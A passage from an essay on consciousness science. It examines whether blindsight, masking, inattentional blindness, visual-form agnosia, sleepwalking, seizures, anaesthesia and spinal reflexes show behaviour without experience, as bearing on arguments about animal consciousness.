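Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), argues that this is a mistake. He thinks GY does have conscious vision on his right, but that it is so poor and so unlike ordinary sight that GY, whose response criterion is too strict, usually doesn't report it.

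### How a strict criterion works

Suppose an experimenter either flashes a faint light or leaves the screen blank, then asks whether you saw a flash. Your visual system is noisy, so the internal signal you base your answer on varies randomly from trial to trial. Say the signal follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, averaging 0 when the screen is blank and 1.5 when there is a flash. Your sensitivity is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, here 1.5. Because the curves overlap, a blank screen will sometimes produce a stronger signal than a flash.

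You therefore have to set a response criterion, the signal strength at which you start saying "yes, I saw it". If you set it at 3.0, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the average signal from a flash, only about 7% of flashes reach it, so you deny seeing the other 93%.

Now the experimenter presents two intervals, puts a flash in one of them, and asks which one it was in. You no longer need a criterion, because you can just pick the interval with the stronger signal. The flash signal minus the blank signal averages 1.5. Since both signals vary, this difference has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, which puts its average 1.06 standard deviations above zero. It is therefore positive about 86% of the time, and you choose correctly whenever it is positive. Moving the criterion changes how often you say "yes" but has no effect on these choices:

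| Criterion | Flashes you deny seeing | Blank screens on which you report a flash | Correct choices between two intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (neutral) | 23% | 23% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 7% | 86% |
| 3.0 | 93% | 0.1% | 86% |

You still choose correctly about 85% of the time when the flash is too weak to make you say "yes", so the good guesses don't come mainly from the few flashes you would have admitted to seeing.

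Someone who denies seeing a stimulus but guesses well about it may have perceived it consciously and answered cautiously, as Phillips argues in his debate with Block. Researchers call this the problem of the criterion. Signal detection theory doesn't show that the person's perception was conscious, because it relates the strength of a signal to the answer given and leaves open whether a signal below the threshold for reporting is experienced.

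### Phillips's case for degraded conscious vision

Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey measured GY's criterion as a distance from the neutral point, so the criterion of 3.0 in the example becomes 2.25 on their scale. GY's was about 1.9 when he had to say whether anything had appeared, and about 0 when he chose between two intervals. Someone with a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of 1.9 for reporting a stimulus would deny about 92% of stimuli but still choose the correct interval 76% of the time.

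They also measured his sensitivity independently of his criterion. For moving stimuli, his sensitivity was the same in both tasks after a standard correction for the extra interval. A strict criterion is therefore enough to explain why GY denies seeing motion that he can detect. For static stimuli, however, his sensitivity was lower when he had to answer yes or no, which was not true of people with normal sight. This suggests that he could use some information when guessing that he could not use when answering yes or no.

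Azzopardi and Cowey later proposed another explanation, which Phillips adopts. If GY's criterion for static stimuli drifts from trial to trial, he may say "yes" to a weak signal and then "no" to a stronger one, which would make him look less sensitive than he is. Drift would not affect a choice between two intervals, because that choice needs no criterion.

Phillips predicts that patients will report seeing more if experimenters ask differently, and there is good evidence that they do. When Stoerig and Barth changed the instruction to patient GY from "press when you see something" to "press when you are aware of something", he pressed for spots across much of the region where he had denied seeing any. Mazzi and colleagues tested a patient, SL, who at first had to classify each trial as either seen or guessed. When they let her choose between no experience, weak experience and two clearer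 levels, she reported weak experiences on some trials she would otherwise have called guesses. On trials where she reported no experience, they found no sign that she did better than chance.

GY sometimes describes what he is aware of, comparing a moving stimulus to "a black shadow moving on a black background". For some very faint stimuli, he suggested an awareness score of minus one or minus two. Phillips argues that nobody can be less than unaware, so some of what GY calls unawareness must be dim awareness. But GY may only have meant that he felt even less sure than usual.

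GY's experience, if he has any, seems to contain no colours or shapes. Alexander and Cowey found that he could tell red from blue 92% of the time, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when he kept his eyes closed until after the coloured patch had appeared. This suggests that he notices how strongly a patch stands out when it appears and uses that to guess its colour. Phillips thinks GY might well be reluctant to call this "seeing". People with normal sight also set strict criteria for reporting very faint stimuli, though usually not as strict as his. GY also has a personal stake. He has thought of himself as half-blind since childhood, laboratories fly him around the world, and his importance to science rests largely on the belief that he perceives things without awareness.

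A strict criterion for reporting awareness could also explain some results that seem to exclude conscious vision. Persaud and Cowey showed GY a striped square in either the upper or the lower half of his blind field and told him to name the half where it was *not*. At high contrast, he wrongly named the square's actual location 62% of the time, almost as often as when he had been told to say where it was (64%). They inferred that the information must be unconscious, since otherwise he would have used it to avoid the square. Phillips suggests that GY still chose the half with the stronger signal unless he thought he actually saw the square. If he rarely counted anything as seeing, he would make the same mistakes. It is also unclear why unconscious information would be available for a slow, deliberate choice of the square's location but not for choosing the other half.

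Another objection, which bears more directly on animals, is that people with blindsight seldom act on what is in their blind field unless prompted, whereas a fish flees from a shadow without prompting. Phillips replies that people don't reach for a glass of water unless they think it is there, so a strict criterion would suppress spontaneous actions as well as reports. Some patients also appear to act on unseen objects without prompting. One of them, TN, had lost V1 on both sides but walked down a corridor unaided, steering around obstacles.

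### Michel and Lau's objections

In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau accept that GY is sometimes aware of fast or high-contrast stimuli, but they base their case on faint patterns that are still or move slowly.

Persaud, Lau and others gave the blindsight patient GY weaker stimuli on his good side so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side but only 3% on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet on his answers on the blind side, so general caution or tiredness can't explain the difference. But his high bets were a poorer guide to which answers were right on that side.

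Phillips argued that equal scores do not imply equal vision. Two people may both tell you correctly that a traffic light is red, one by its colour and the other, who is colour-blind, by its position. GY might likewise use a stricter criterion for reporting whatever vision he has in his blind right field than for reporting ordinary sight. Michel and Lau reply that, even within the blind field, his reports of awareness vary with the contrast, speed or location of the stimulus in ways that his accuracy does not match. Studies of people with normal sight suggest that people are not very good at using different criteria for different locations. Phillips therefore has to say that the small changes in the stimulus alter what GY experiences. Michel and Lau call this ad hoc unless he can show what else the difference in experience explains.

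Another objection applies to matched comparisons in general. *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* compares controlling for signal strength to controlling for bone length when studying whether tall people do better at basketball. If having a stronger signal is part of being conscious of something, holding signal strength fixed removes some of what researchers want to study. Michel and Lau can answer that signal strength and consciousness dissociate in blindsight, but Phillips disputes this.

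Michel and Lau's second complaint is that the awareness that patients report is often too vague to explain what they can do. A feeling that something appeared on the right, for example, isn't enough to judge which way it was tilted. SL reported awareness on more than half of the trials in Mazzi's experiment, but performed at chance in four of the five tasks. Michel and Lau suspect that patients often learn to recognise a stimulus by side effects of their visual processing, such as eye movements. *Blindsight is unconscious perception* similarly argues that the awareness that remains in blindsight is indirect and lacks the felt character of conscious sight.

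The colour experiment partly answers this. A vague feeling can tell you which of two colours you are looking at if one of them reliably produces a stronger feeling. Another patient, DB, said "green" when he had a stronger feeling of something being there, and "red" when he felt there was nothing. But it is harder to see how this would work for two lines that differ only in tilt, since there is no obvious reason for one to produce a stronger feeling than the other.

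The deepest disagreement is about what a criterion is. Michel and Lau distinguish the response criterion, which governs what you say, from a perceptual criterion, which a signal must exceed before you experience anything. The neurons that help you recognise elephants sometimes fire when no elephants are around, without giving you faint experiences of elephants. Some illusions also appear in the measurements as criterion shifts, although they plainly change how things look or sound. GY's brain damage may have left his perceptual criterion too high for the signals he still receives. If so, his strict answers would be accurate reports of having no experience.

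Phillips considered this possibility in his original article and gave two reasons for preferring his own account. His account needs one kind of criterion instead of two, and changing the wording of an instruction seems more likely to affect what GY says than what he sees. The second reason is stronger, but it applies best to the bright spots and moving patterns for which new wording has produced new reports. It applies less well to the faint static patterns on which Michel and Lau rely. They add that if researchers may never interpret a shift of criterion as a change in experience, no result could count as a loss of awareness with sensitivity intact.

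### Masked pictures

People with normal sight also guess well about pictures they say they didn't see. Researchers usually produce this effect with masking. In a 2006 experiment by Lau and Passingham, people judged whether a shape was a diamond or a square, and a mask followed the shape after 33 or 104 milliseconds. People were equally accurate at both delays but less often said they had seen the shape at the shorter one. However, Phillips cites Jannati and Di Lollo's finding that at 33 milliseconds the shape and the mask blend into a single object. People can work out from the blend which shape it contains and still reasonably say they didn't see the shape itself.

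Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau tried in 2015 to remove the criterion. Each trial had two intervals, one with a masked grating that tilted left or right and one with only the masks. People guessed the tilt in both intervals, then chose which guess to bet on. If they could perceive the grating unconsciously, then at some low contrast they should guess its tilt correctly more than half the time but bet on the interval with the grating no more than half the time. Peters and Lau found no such contrast. Whenever people could guess the tilt better than chance, they also bet on the interval with the grating more often than chance, about as often as an ideal observer would with the same signals.

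Lau is also a defender of blindsight. The two positions are compatible, because damage to V1 might separate sensitivity from awareness even if masking does not. In any case, the bets don't settle what people experienced. Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025), in *Studying unconscious processing*, mention Phillips's doubt about whether choosing between intervals measures subjective experience at all. An unconscious signal that is good enough to guide a guess might also be good enough to guide a bet. Phillips, in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (2021), argues for a different way of dividing the burden of proof: we should assume that perception is conscious until someone shows otherwise. (If masked pictures are dimly seen, Birch's proposed masking test on bees would compare clear experience with faint experience, not with none.)

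Priming experiments create a harder problem for Phillips. A digit appears briefly, hidden by masks, followed by a visible digit, and people say whether the visible digit is larger or smaller than 5. Researchers test whether the hidden digit affects this response, and separately ask people to guess whether the hidden digit was larger or smaller than 5. If the hidden digit affects the response even though people guess no better than chance, a strict criterion cannot explain the result, because people have no sensitivity to the hidden digit that the criterion could conceal.

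Such results are difficult to establish. Stockart and colleagues warn that people who guess at the end of a long session may be too tired or bored to use what they saw. They may also have seen a part of the stimulus other than the one the experimenter asks about. Researchers who make the stimulus weak enough to guarantee chance performance may also remove the effect.

Stockart and colleagues, a group of 32 researchers with different views about consciousness, voted on how to study unconscious processing. They recommend both asking people what they experienced and testing what they can discriminate. They say there is currently no definitive way to tell unconscious processing from cautious reporting when someone denies seeing a stimulus but discriminates it well. Phillips agrees in *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, and thinks blindsight would remain in dispute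 even if everyone followed all the group's advice.

For practical purposes, the group defines conscious processing as having a reportable experience of the relevant content. By that definition, a hidden quale is unconscious, however vivid it is. An experiment that meets the group's standards can therefore show that people could not report a stimulus, but it can't be evidence against hidden qualia. The group acknowledges that some theorists would object and suggests that "subjectively unreported" may be a more neutral label than "subjectively invisible".

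### Inattentional blindness

People can also miss something large and plainly visible because they are attending to something else. In one experiment, about half of the people counting basketball passes failed to report a woman in a gorilla suit who walked through the game. Researchers usually infer that they were unaware of her.

*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with more than 25,000 people. In one, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with the cross for a fifth of a second. Of 374 people, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told them there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those 107, 63.6% chose correctly, when guessing would give 50%. In a later experiment, even the 204 people who were highly confident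 that they had noticed nothing did slightly better than chance.

The researchers also measured the criterion by asking the same question to people who had been shown nothing extra. In one experiment, 29% of people shown a coloured shape crossing the screen for five seconds denied noticing anything, while 7% of those not shown it claimed to have noticed something. With a neutral criterion these figures would be equal, so people were biased towards answering "no". On the scale Azzopardi and Cowey used for GY, the participants' criterion was 0.45, much less strict than his.

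Each person can be surprised only once, so these results are for groups and may hide large differences between people. We would get 63.6% if about 27% of the people who denied noticing anything had seen which side the line was on and the rest guessed. In the five-second experiment, the people who denied noticing the shape were close to chance on its colour (roughly 52% correct), which could happen if only about one in twenty had seen it. Nartker and colleagues prefer to treat awareness as a matter of degree, partly because people who were less confident in their "no" were more accurate about the line. Slight awareness in many people could produce that pattern, but so could a mixture of people who saw the line and people who didn't.

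They also accept that the remaining sensitivity might be unconscious, though they treat a deliberate judgement about a stimulus as evidence of conscious perception unless there is good reason to think otherwise. And because the experimenter always asks afterwards, some people may have seen the line and forgotten it. The result does at least show that reports of noticing nothing are poor evidence that a group of people took in nothing. It would be rash to use the gorilla experiment as a model of how an animal might see without experience.

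### Vision for action

In 1988, carbon monoxide poisoning damaged the brain of a woman whom the psychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale call Dee Fletcher. She could still see colours and textures, but could no longer recognise shapes or judge which way things were turned. When Milner and Goodale held up a disc with a slot in it and asked her to turn a card to match the slot, she did very badly. When they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as she reached and did almost as well as anyone else. She also couldn't use her finger and thumb to show how wide a block was, but when she reached to pick it up, she opened them to the right width before touching it.

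Milner and Goodale explain this by dividing vision into two streams. A ventral stream, from V1 to the temporal lobe, lets us recognise things and gives us conscious sight. A dorsal stream, from V1 to the parietal lobe, guides our movements from moment to moment without producing any conscious experience. On this view, Dee had lost much of the ventral stream but kept the dorsal one.

A strict criterion for reporting awareness doesn't explain Dee's results well. Experimenters asked her to match the slot's angle, not to say whether she had seen it. Someone with a faint impression of the angle should match it fairly well, and she didn't. This makes her a stronger case for unconscious perception than GY.

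The main challenge concerns touch. In 2012, Thomas Schenk used a mirror so that Dee saw a block in one place while reaching to another, where there was nothing to feel. Her grip no longer matched the block's width. Schenk suggested that she normally adjusts her grip by learning from what she touches, and can't do this when she judges width by eye. In 2014, Robert Whitwell, Milner, Goodale and colleagues responded by varying how wide the object looked while keeping the object she touched the same width, so that touch gave her no information about what she saw. Her grip still followed the visible width. It seems she needed an object to grasp but didn't need feedback about its size.

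Experiments on healthy people at first seemed to show the same division. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc looks larger when small circles surround it and smaller when large circles do. Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale reported in 1995 that when people picked up a disc, their grip mostly matched its true size. But the participants had judged the discs by comparing two side by side, and had grasped them one at a time. When Volker Franz and colleagues made the tasks more alike in 2000, the illusion affected grasping about as much as judgement. In 2016, Karl Kopiske and colleagues tested 144 people in four laboratories and confirmed that the illusion affects grasping. They also ruled out the suggestion, made by some defenders of the two streams, that people were merely treating the surrounding circles as obstacles. The illusion therefore gives little support to the idea of a separate, unconscious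 system for action.

Fleming and Michel have argued that conscious vision is too slow to guide action as it happens. Arstila and Railo, in *Too slow to see?*, reply that conscious perception can emerge about 200 milliseconds after a stimulus and guide behaviour. That would be early enough to shape much of an ordinary reach, though perhaps not its fastest corrections. Phillips suggests reconsidering whether a single conscious signal might control all our actions. Anyone who holds this view would have to explain why the signal guided Dee's fingers but was of so little use to her when she was asked to match a width.

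Even if Milner and Goodale are right about her, Dee saw the block. She could tell you its colour and that it was in front of her, and she consciously decided to pick it up, but she seems not to have experienced its width. Her case is good evidence that a well-shaped grip doesn't require an experience of the object's width. It is much weaker evidence that a crab that picks up a pebble might have no visual experience at all.

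### Under-reported or hidden?

If Phillips is right, we can explain GY's case without hidden qualia. When asked differently, GY reports noticing shadows and flickers. His experiences are at most partially hidden in Shiller's sense, and many may just be under-reported. A higher-order theorist who thinks hidden qualia are impossible could accept everything Phillips says about GY.

It makes no difference to the discount argument why the report was mistaken, but writers on animal consciousness often treat hidden qualia as the only way the human evidence could be wrong. Suppose a frog snaps at a moving speck, and a critic objects that GY can respond to movement without experiencing it. GY isn't an example of this if he experienced the movement dimly and didn't say so, or if he had a vivid experience that he could never have introspected. The first explanation, which is Phillips's, is much easier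 to test and already has some evidence in its favour.

However, this helps the case for conscious experience in frogs only a little. If Phillips is right, GY's own visual experience is faint, so it would support attributing only faint visual experience to an animal that can do what GY does.

Phillips deliberately limits his argument to choices that people make on purpose. It doesn't cover reflexes, such as the pupil's response to light, or cases in which a stimulus in the blind field merely affects how someone responds to another stimulus that she sees. The argument therefore gives us no reason to think that either involves an experience. The same is true of priming by a masked digit that people really cannot guess, if experimenters have established any such cases, of very fast corrections to a reach already under way, and of the way Dee's grip matches the width of the block.

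A better question or a more patient experimenter would not help in these cases. If the information can't affect people's choices even when they have to guess, there is no sign of a weak experience that they are declining to mention. Anyone who thinks they still experienced the digit or the width must say either that the experience was strictly hidden or that it belonged to a conscious subsystem. Phillips elsewhere distinguishes what a visual system represents from what the individual perceives, which suggests the simpler reading that part of the brain registered the digit but the person did not perceive it at all.

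GY's responses to faint static patterns are harder to classify. He can make choices about the patterns, so he could have ordinary conscious experience of them that he under-reports, as Phillips describes. But if Michel and Lau are right that these signals fall below a perceptual criterion, GY accurately reports whatever experience he can introspect. We could then treat him as conscious of the patterns only by accepting hidden qualia or a conscious subsystem.

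## Are people who act while asleep, in a seizure or under anaesthesia without experience?

Experimenters can question GY while he is looking at a stimulus. With someone who acts in her sleep, during a seizure or under anaesthesia, they usually have to wait until the episode is over, when she may have forgotten it. These people matter to the discount argument because they do far more than guess where a light is. Some walk about, hold conversations or follow instructions, and later say they remember none of it.

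The neurologist Antonio Damasio was talking with a patient when the man stopped mid-sentence and stared at the wall. Damasio spoke his name and got no answer. The man smacked his lips, picked up a cup of coffee and drank from it. He touched a vase of flowers, then stood up and walked slowly to the door, still not answering Damasio's questions. When Damasio called him again, he looked perplexed and said, "What?"

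Coefficient Giving quotes this story as an example of fairly sophisticated behaviour that people seem to do without awareness. The man must have detected the cup, since he drank from it. It is harder to know whether he tasted the coffee. He would have been just as silent if he had tasted it but could not speak, and he might have said "What?" because he had already forgotten it.

### Forgotten or split off

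William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) mentions similar cases, in which patients eat dinner in a restaurant and pay for it during an epileptic attack, and know nothing about it afterwards. He thought the patients had been conscious and had forgotten almost at once, though some of his contemporaries took such cases as proof that thinking can be unconscious. James gave the same explanation for sleepwalkers who do rational things, and compared them to hypnotised people, who often remember nothing of the trance unless the hypnotist has told them that they will.

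He also suggested that an experience might be split off from the rest of the person's mind and so belong to a conscious subsystem. The psychologist Pierre Janet had a patient, Lucie, who noticed nobody else while she was deep in conversation. If Janet whispered an order behind her, she carried it out, apparently without knowing it. James saw something similar in a healthy young man who could write with a planchette, a small board that holds a pencil. When James pricked his writing hand hard, the man did not notice, but in his writing he accused James of hurting the hand.

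The demonstrations are weak evidence of a second consciousness. Janet's patients were highly suggestible, and someone who expects his hand to write by itself may also accept the suggestion that it feels by itself. But even if Janet misunderstood Lucie, experiences could still be forgotten or split off from a person's main consciousness.

James allowed that a brain process might produce the same result as a thought without involving any experience. *William James and the Unconscious* argues that psychologists have misread him for a century. On this reading, he accepted much of what we now call unconscious processing, and his target was the theory that mental states consist of elementary mental units, whose defenders had taken over the word "unconscious". He did deny that a feeling could exist without being felt.

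He also distinguished having a mental state from knowing all about it. Someone who realises that he has been in love for weeks is putting a name to a feeling he already had. Believers in hidden qualia must extend this distinction to feelings that a person could not discover however long he thought about them.

### Sleepwalking

Sleepwalking, sleep terrors and confusional arousals happen when someone partly wakes from deep sleep. In a confusional arousal, the sleeper may sit up, look around and talk. *Shared local brain dynamics in pediatric and adult non-rapid eye movement parasomnias* (2026) puts the prevalence of these disorders at up to 13% in childhood and 2% in adults. As recently as 2018, the review *Adult NREM Parasomnias* described the episodes as involving "the absence of conscious awareness".

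Most researchers who have asked patients about this asked them to think back over a lifetime of episodes. Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, asked them straight away. They recorded the brain activity of 22 patients during a night's sleep and again after 25 hours without sleep, when they also played increasingly loud tones to set off episodes. As soon as an episode ended, an experimenter called the patient's name over an intercom and asked what she had just been experiencing. If she described nothing, she had to say whether she had experienced something and lost the content, or had experienced nothing at all. The experimenters got answers after 57 episodes:

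| Answer | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Described an experience | 32 | 56% |
| Had an experience but could not recall its content | 14 | 25% |
| Had no experience | 11 | 19% |

Most of the experiences they described were dreamlike and urgent. One patient needed to save ladybirds from dying, and another was looking for a baby daughter who had fallen off the bed. In 47% of these cases, the patient's actions clearly matched the experience described.

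The discount argument depends on the eleven episodes without reported experience. In four of them, the patient looked frightened. One man sat up in bed looking frightened but later said he had just turned over. These patients may have felt nothing, or they may have felt something and forgotten it within seconds.

The brain recordings favour the first explanation. In the 20 seconds before patients moved, the back of the cortex showed less of the slow activity typical of deep sleep when they later reported an experience than when they reported none. The same was true when they recalled having an experience but not its content, though the evidence was weaker. Activity in and around the right hippocampus, which helps to form memories, differed depending on whether they remembered the content. If the patients who reported nothing had dreamt as usual and forgotten it, their recordings should have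 resembled those of the patients who knew they had forgotten something.

This is useful evidence against forgetting, though it comes from only eleven episodes in seven people. It is little evidence against hidden qualia because, as with G.K.'s face area, researchers learned what the activity means from people who could report their experiences.

Valomon, De Cuntis and colleagues (2026), in *High-density EEG signature of NREM sleep parasomnia episodes*, also questioned patients immediately but heard about experiences less often. Patients reported an experience after 56% of sleep-talking episodes and 47% of confusional arousals. For confusional arousals, the rate was 33% when patients had mostly just looked around and 61% when they had made purposeful movements. Cataldi and colleagues likewise found that more elaborate behaviour tended to go with reports of experience.

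Writers on animal consciousness usually mention sleepwalking to show that complex behaviour does not require experience. Muehlhauser wondered whether fish are always sleepwalking. But if they were, and they resembled these patients, they would have experiences quite often, and more often when doing something complicated.

However, a dreaming sleepwalker may not experience what she is reacting to. Someone who steps around a chair while dreaming of a beach is having an experience, but perhaps not of the chair. Cataldi and colleagues triggered some episodes with a loud tone, and only two of the 18 experiences that patients described from those episodes included anything like a sound. So sleepwalking may still show that people can respond to an object without experiencing it, even if sleepwalkers are a poor example of people acting with no experience at all.

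Both studies mostly recorded short, mild episodes. None of Cataldi's patients left the bed, and half of the episodes lasted 22 seconds or less. We know much less about what people experience when they walk through the house or, as a few have reportedly done, drive a car.

### Seizures

Damasio's patient had an absence seizure followed by an automatism, a stretch of apparently purposeful behaviour during which he did not respond to anyone. Absence seizures are most common in children. A child stops what she is doing, stares for a few seconds to half a minute, and then carries on with no memory of the gap. *Molecular Mechanisms Underlying the Generation of Absence Seizures* gives the example of a child who is counting when the seizure starts and resumes from the same number when it ends.

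*Interruption of rat absence seizures by auditory stimulation* (2025) says that researchers have not fully established what kind of impairment absence seizures cause. During a seizure, some children can continue with a task they were given beforehand, and even respond to some stimuli and not others. The effect also varies from one seizure to the next. *Mechanism of impaired consciousness in absence seizures* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2016) used this variation to compare brain activity in seizures that disrupted a child's performance with activity in seizures that spared it. A diagnosis of absence seizures therefore doesn't tell us what a child could do during a particular seizure, let alone what, if anything, she felt.

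Amnesia after other kinds of seizure can also be misleading. *A practical guide to the updated seizure classification 2025* describes a 32-year-old man who could repeat test words during a seizure but could not recall them afterwards. The guide classifies him as conscious because he could respond. If his doctors had only questioned him later, they would have had no sign that he had been responsive.

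The 2026 case report *Ictal fear of death with preserved context dependent speech and postictal amnesia* describes a patient who, during one seizure, begged his mother to hold him, said that he was fighting for his life, and asked a nurse whether she could see him shaking. During another, he pleaded with people to hold him so that he would stay alive. He had amnesia afterwards. It seems likely that he felt fear rather than merely producing the words, because he spoke to the people around him about what was happening, in two languages, and it is hard to see what more a frightened man could have done to convince them.

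In *Out-of-body experiences associated with seizures*, 55 of 100 patients recalled some experience connected with their seizures, and 30 of them said it happened during the seizure. Most described only brief fragments, and many had trouble saying when the fragments had occurred. The other 45 patients may have had no experiences or may have forgotten them.

The frightened man's case doesn't show that Damasio's patient felt something, because they had different kinds of seizure. The frightened man talked, whereas Damasio's patient ignored every question, and that silence is better evidence of a lack of experience than amnesia alone would be. Still, drinking from a cup takes sight, touch and some idea of what a cup is for, and he may have been capable of all this while unable to understand or produce speech. Asking him at the time would not have helped, and his later memory was of little use,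 so we can't tell from his case whether he had no experience, one he forgot or one he could not have introspected.

### Anaesthesia

James remarks that people who have had an operation under ether often have no sense of a gap, and learn that time has passed only by seeing the wound. Modern surgeons often give patients a drug that paralyses the muscles, so a patient who woke up during the operation would be unable to move or speak. Questioning patients after they recover doesn't reliably show whether they woke up, because, as *General Anesthesia* points out, they rarely form explicit memories of what they experienced.

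In the isolated forearm technique, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm before injecting the paralysing drug. The cuff keeps the drug out of the forearm, so the hand can still move and the anaesthetist can ask the patient to squeeze. Researchers treat a squeeze on request as a sign of connected consciousness, meaning experience of what is going on around the patient.

Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018), in *Isolated forearm technique*, combined 22 studies and found that 393 of 1,131 patients (35%) responded at some point. Of the 485 patients later asked about their memories, only 30 (6%) recalled anything of the operation.

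The 35% figure is probably much too high for ordinary surgery. Linassi and colleagues judged most of the studies to be of low quality, and many used light anaesthesia. The largest, *Incidence of connected consciousness after tracheal intubation* (Sanders et al., 2017), found that 12 of 260 patients (4.6%) responded after the anaesthetist inserted a breathing tube. The rate was higher in *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, where 37 of 338 patients aged 18 to 40 (11%) responded, including 13% of the women and 6% of the men.

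Some patients also signalled that they were in pain by giving a second squeeze. Five of Sanders's twelve responders did this. In the study of young adults, nearly half of the responders did so, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (2022), and no patient in that study remembered the commands afterwards.

Researchers who rely on patients' memories find far less awareness. For *Inhalation of volatile anesthetics via a laryngeal mask*, staff visited patients within a day of their operations, and a committee confirmed 16 cases of remembered awareness among 61,436 people, or about one in 3,800. The two methods cover different hospitals and different moments in an operation, so we can't compare their rates directly. But if a squeeze is a sign of experience, the gap is so wide that forgetting must account for much of it.

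There is some doubt about whether patients who squeeze a hand on request under anaesthesia are having experiences. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (2025) urges caution because patients in these studies consistently fail to move their hands to alert anyone unless someone speaks to them. A person who woke during surgery and felt the knife would surely wave, so the squeeze may be an automatic response to a familiar kind of request.

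The drugs might also take away a patient's initiative without taking away her pain. And to respond correctly when asked to squeeze again if it hurts, she has to understand the condition and check whether it holds. If only about half of the responders squeezed again, they weren't just squeezing at every request. It seems more likely than not that the patients who signalled pain were in pain and forgot it. Their experience would not have been hidden, since they reported it at the time.

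A patient who doesn't move a hand on command may still be experiencing something. In one of the studies that Linassi and colleagues list, none of 68 patients responded to commands, yet five later remembered something of the operation. In *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, people who had just been unresponsive reported dreamlike experiences in 4 of 11 interviews after the drug propofol, 5 of 11 after sevoflurane and 15 of 18 after dexmedetomidine. None reported experiencing the room around them.

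The discount argument depends on an example of someone who behaves in complex ways, as an animal does, but feels nothing. Very deep anaesthesia may well abolish experience, but a patient under it does almost nothing, and the patients who obey commands are the ones most likely to be feeling something.

### The decapitated frog

An anaesthetised patient's limbs may jerk when the surgeon cuts, unless she has been given a paralysing drug. Nineteenth-century physiologists wanted to know how much an animal could do without a brain. Alexander Klein (2016) recounts the resulting dispute in *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*.

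In 1853 Eduard Pflüger published experiments in which he put acid on the thigh of a decapitated frog. The frog wiped the acid off with one foot. When he amputated that foot and applied the acid again, the frog typically used the other foot, or rubbed its thigh against something nearby, rather than just waving its stump. Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord can produce consciousness by itself.

The philosopher Hermann Lotze replied that the frog's nervous system might have learned these movements while the frog still had a brain, and might now produce them mechanically. But headless frogs also cope with situations they are very unlikely to have met before. If an experimenter holds one leg straight up from the body and puts acid on it, the frog raises the other leg into the same odd position to wipe the acid off.

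Later experimenters worked out which abilities depend on which parts of the brain. A frog that has lost only its cerebral hemispheres does nothing unless prompted, but it can hop around a barrier towards a window if someone irritates its hind legs. T. H. Huxley compared it to an animal in a trance. A frog with no brain can't turn itself over or breathe unaided, but William Rutherford reported in 1871 that such a frog would still switch feet to wipe away acid.

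Pflüger's ally George Henry Lewes used these results to pose a dilemma. He was confident that he could find in a brainless frog any behaviour his opponents chose as the mark of sensation and will. They would then have to accept that the frog has sensations or admit that behaviour gives no reason to think that intact animals or even other people have them.

Lewes's opponents could have answered him by pointing out that a behaviour can be some evidence of feeling without being proof of it, and that an intact frog gives us more evidence than a spinal cord does. But his argument exposes a weakness in how people use such cases. They conclude that wiping is not a sign of feeling because they are sure that the cord feels nothing, so they can't then justify that certainty by saying that the cord shows no sign of feeling.

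Klein argues that experiments showed what frogs can do but could not directly settle whether the spinal cord feels, because both sides could accept every result. In his view, the dispute ended when one side's assumptions led to more fruitful research. This was a good reason for physiologists to explain reflexes without mentioning feelings, but a less direct reason to think that there are no feelings.

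A spinal cord cut off from the brain can also learn. Browning and Birch mention work by Colin Allen, James Grau and Mary Meagher on pain-like behaviour in such cords. In Grau's experiments, a rat with a severed cord received a shock to its hind leg whenever the leg dropped, and gradually held the leg up for longer. A second rat received the same shocks at the same times, whatever its own leg was doing. It did not learn to lift the leg, and later had trouble learning to even when lifting would have prevented the shocks. The cord was therefore responding to the connection between the leg's position and the shock.

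Unlike the rats, people with severed spinal cords can report what they feel. If a doctor pinches such a patient's toe, her leg may pull away while she watches it and says that she feels nothing. She is awake, can attend closely to her foot and answers at once, so we can rule out forgetting and under-reporting with more confidence than for a sleepwalker or an anaesthetised patient. A hidden pain in her brain is also unlikely, because the signal from her toe does not reach it.

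The only serious alternative is Pflüger's view that the cord has feelings that aren't hers, which she therefore can't report. We can only reply that the cord is small and simple compared with the brain, and that damage to it seems to take away experience only by cutting off signals to and from the brain. Those are reasonable grounds for doubt, but they depend on assumptions about what experience requires.

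### Unfelt pleasure and pain

Browning and Birch's claim that some human emotion is unconscious relies partly on a 2003 article by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, *What is an unconscious emotion?* Berridge and Winkielman use "liking", in quotation marks, for the basic reaction to something pleasant, whether or not anyone feels it, and "wanting" for the motivation to get a reward. Rats that have lost almost all of the brain chemical dopamine still lick their lips at a sweet taste, but they won't make the effort to eat. This is good evidence that "liking" and "wanting" are different processes, but it doesn't show whether the rats feel either of them.

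Evidence of a reaction without feeling has to come from people. Winkielman, Berridge and Julia Wilbarger showed people happy or angry faces, each masked by a neutral one. Thirsty participants then poured and drank more of a fruit drink after happy faces than after angry ones, but the faces did not change how participants said they felt.

Winkielman and his colleagues infer that the faces caused an emotional reaction that nobody felt. But the happy faces may have improved people's mood too little to change their ratings, or may have made the drink seem more appealing without affecting their mood. Even if nobody felt the reaction, it had only a small effect on people who were consciously thirsty and consciously drinking. That would not show that an animal could seek food, enjoy it and come back for more while feeling nothing.

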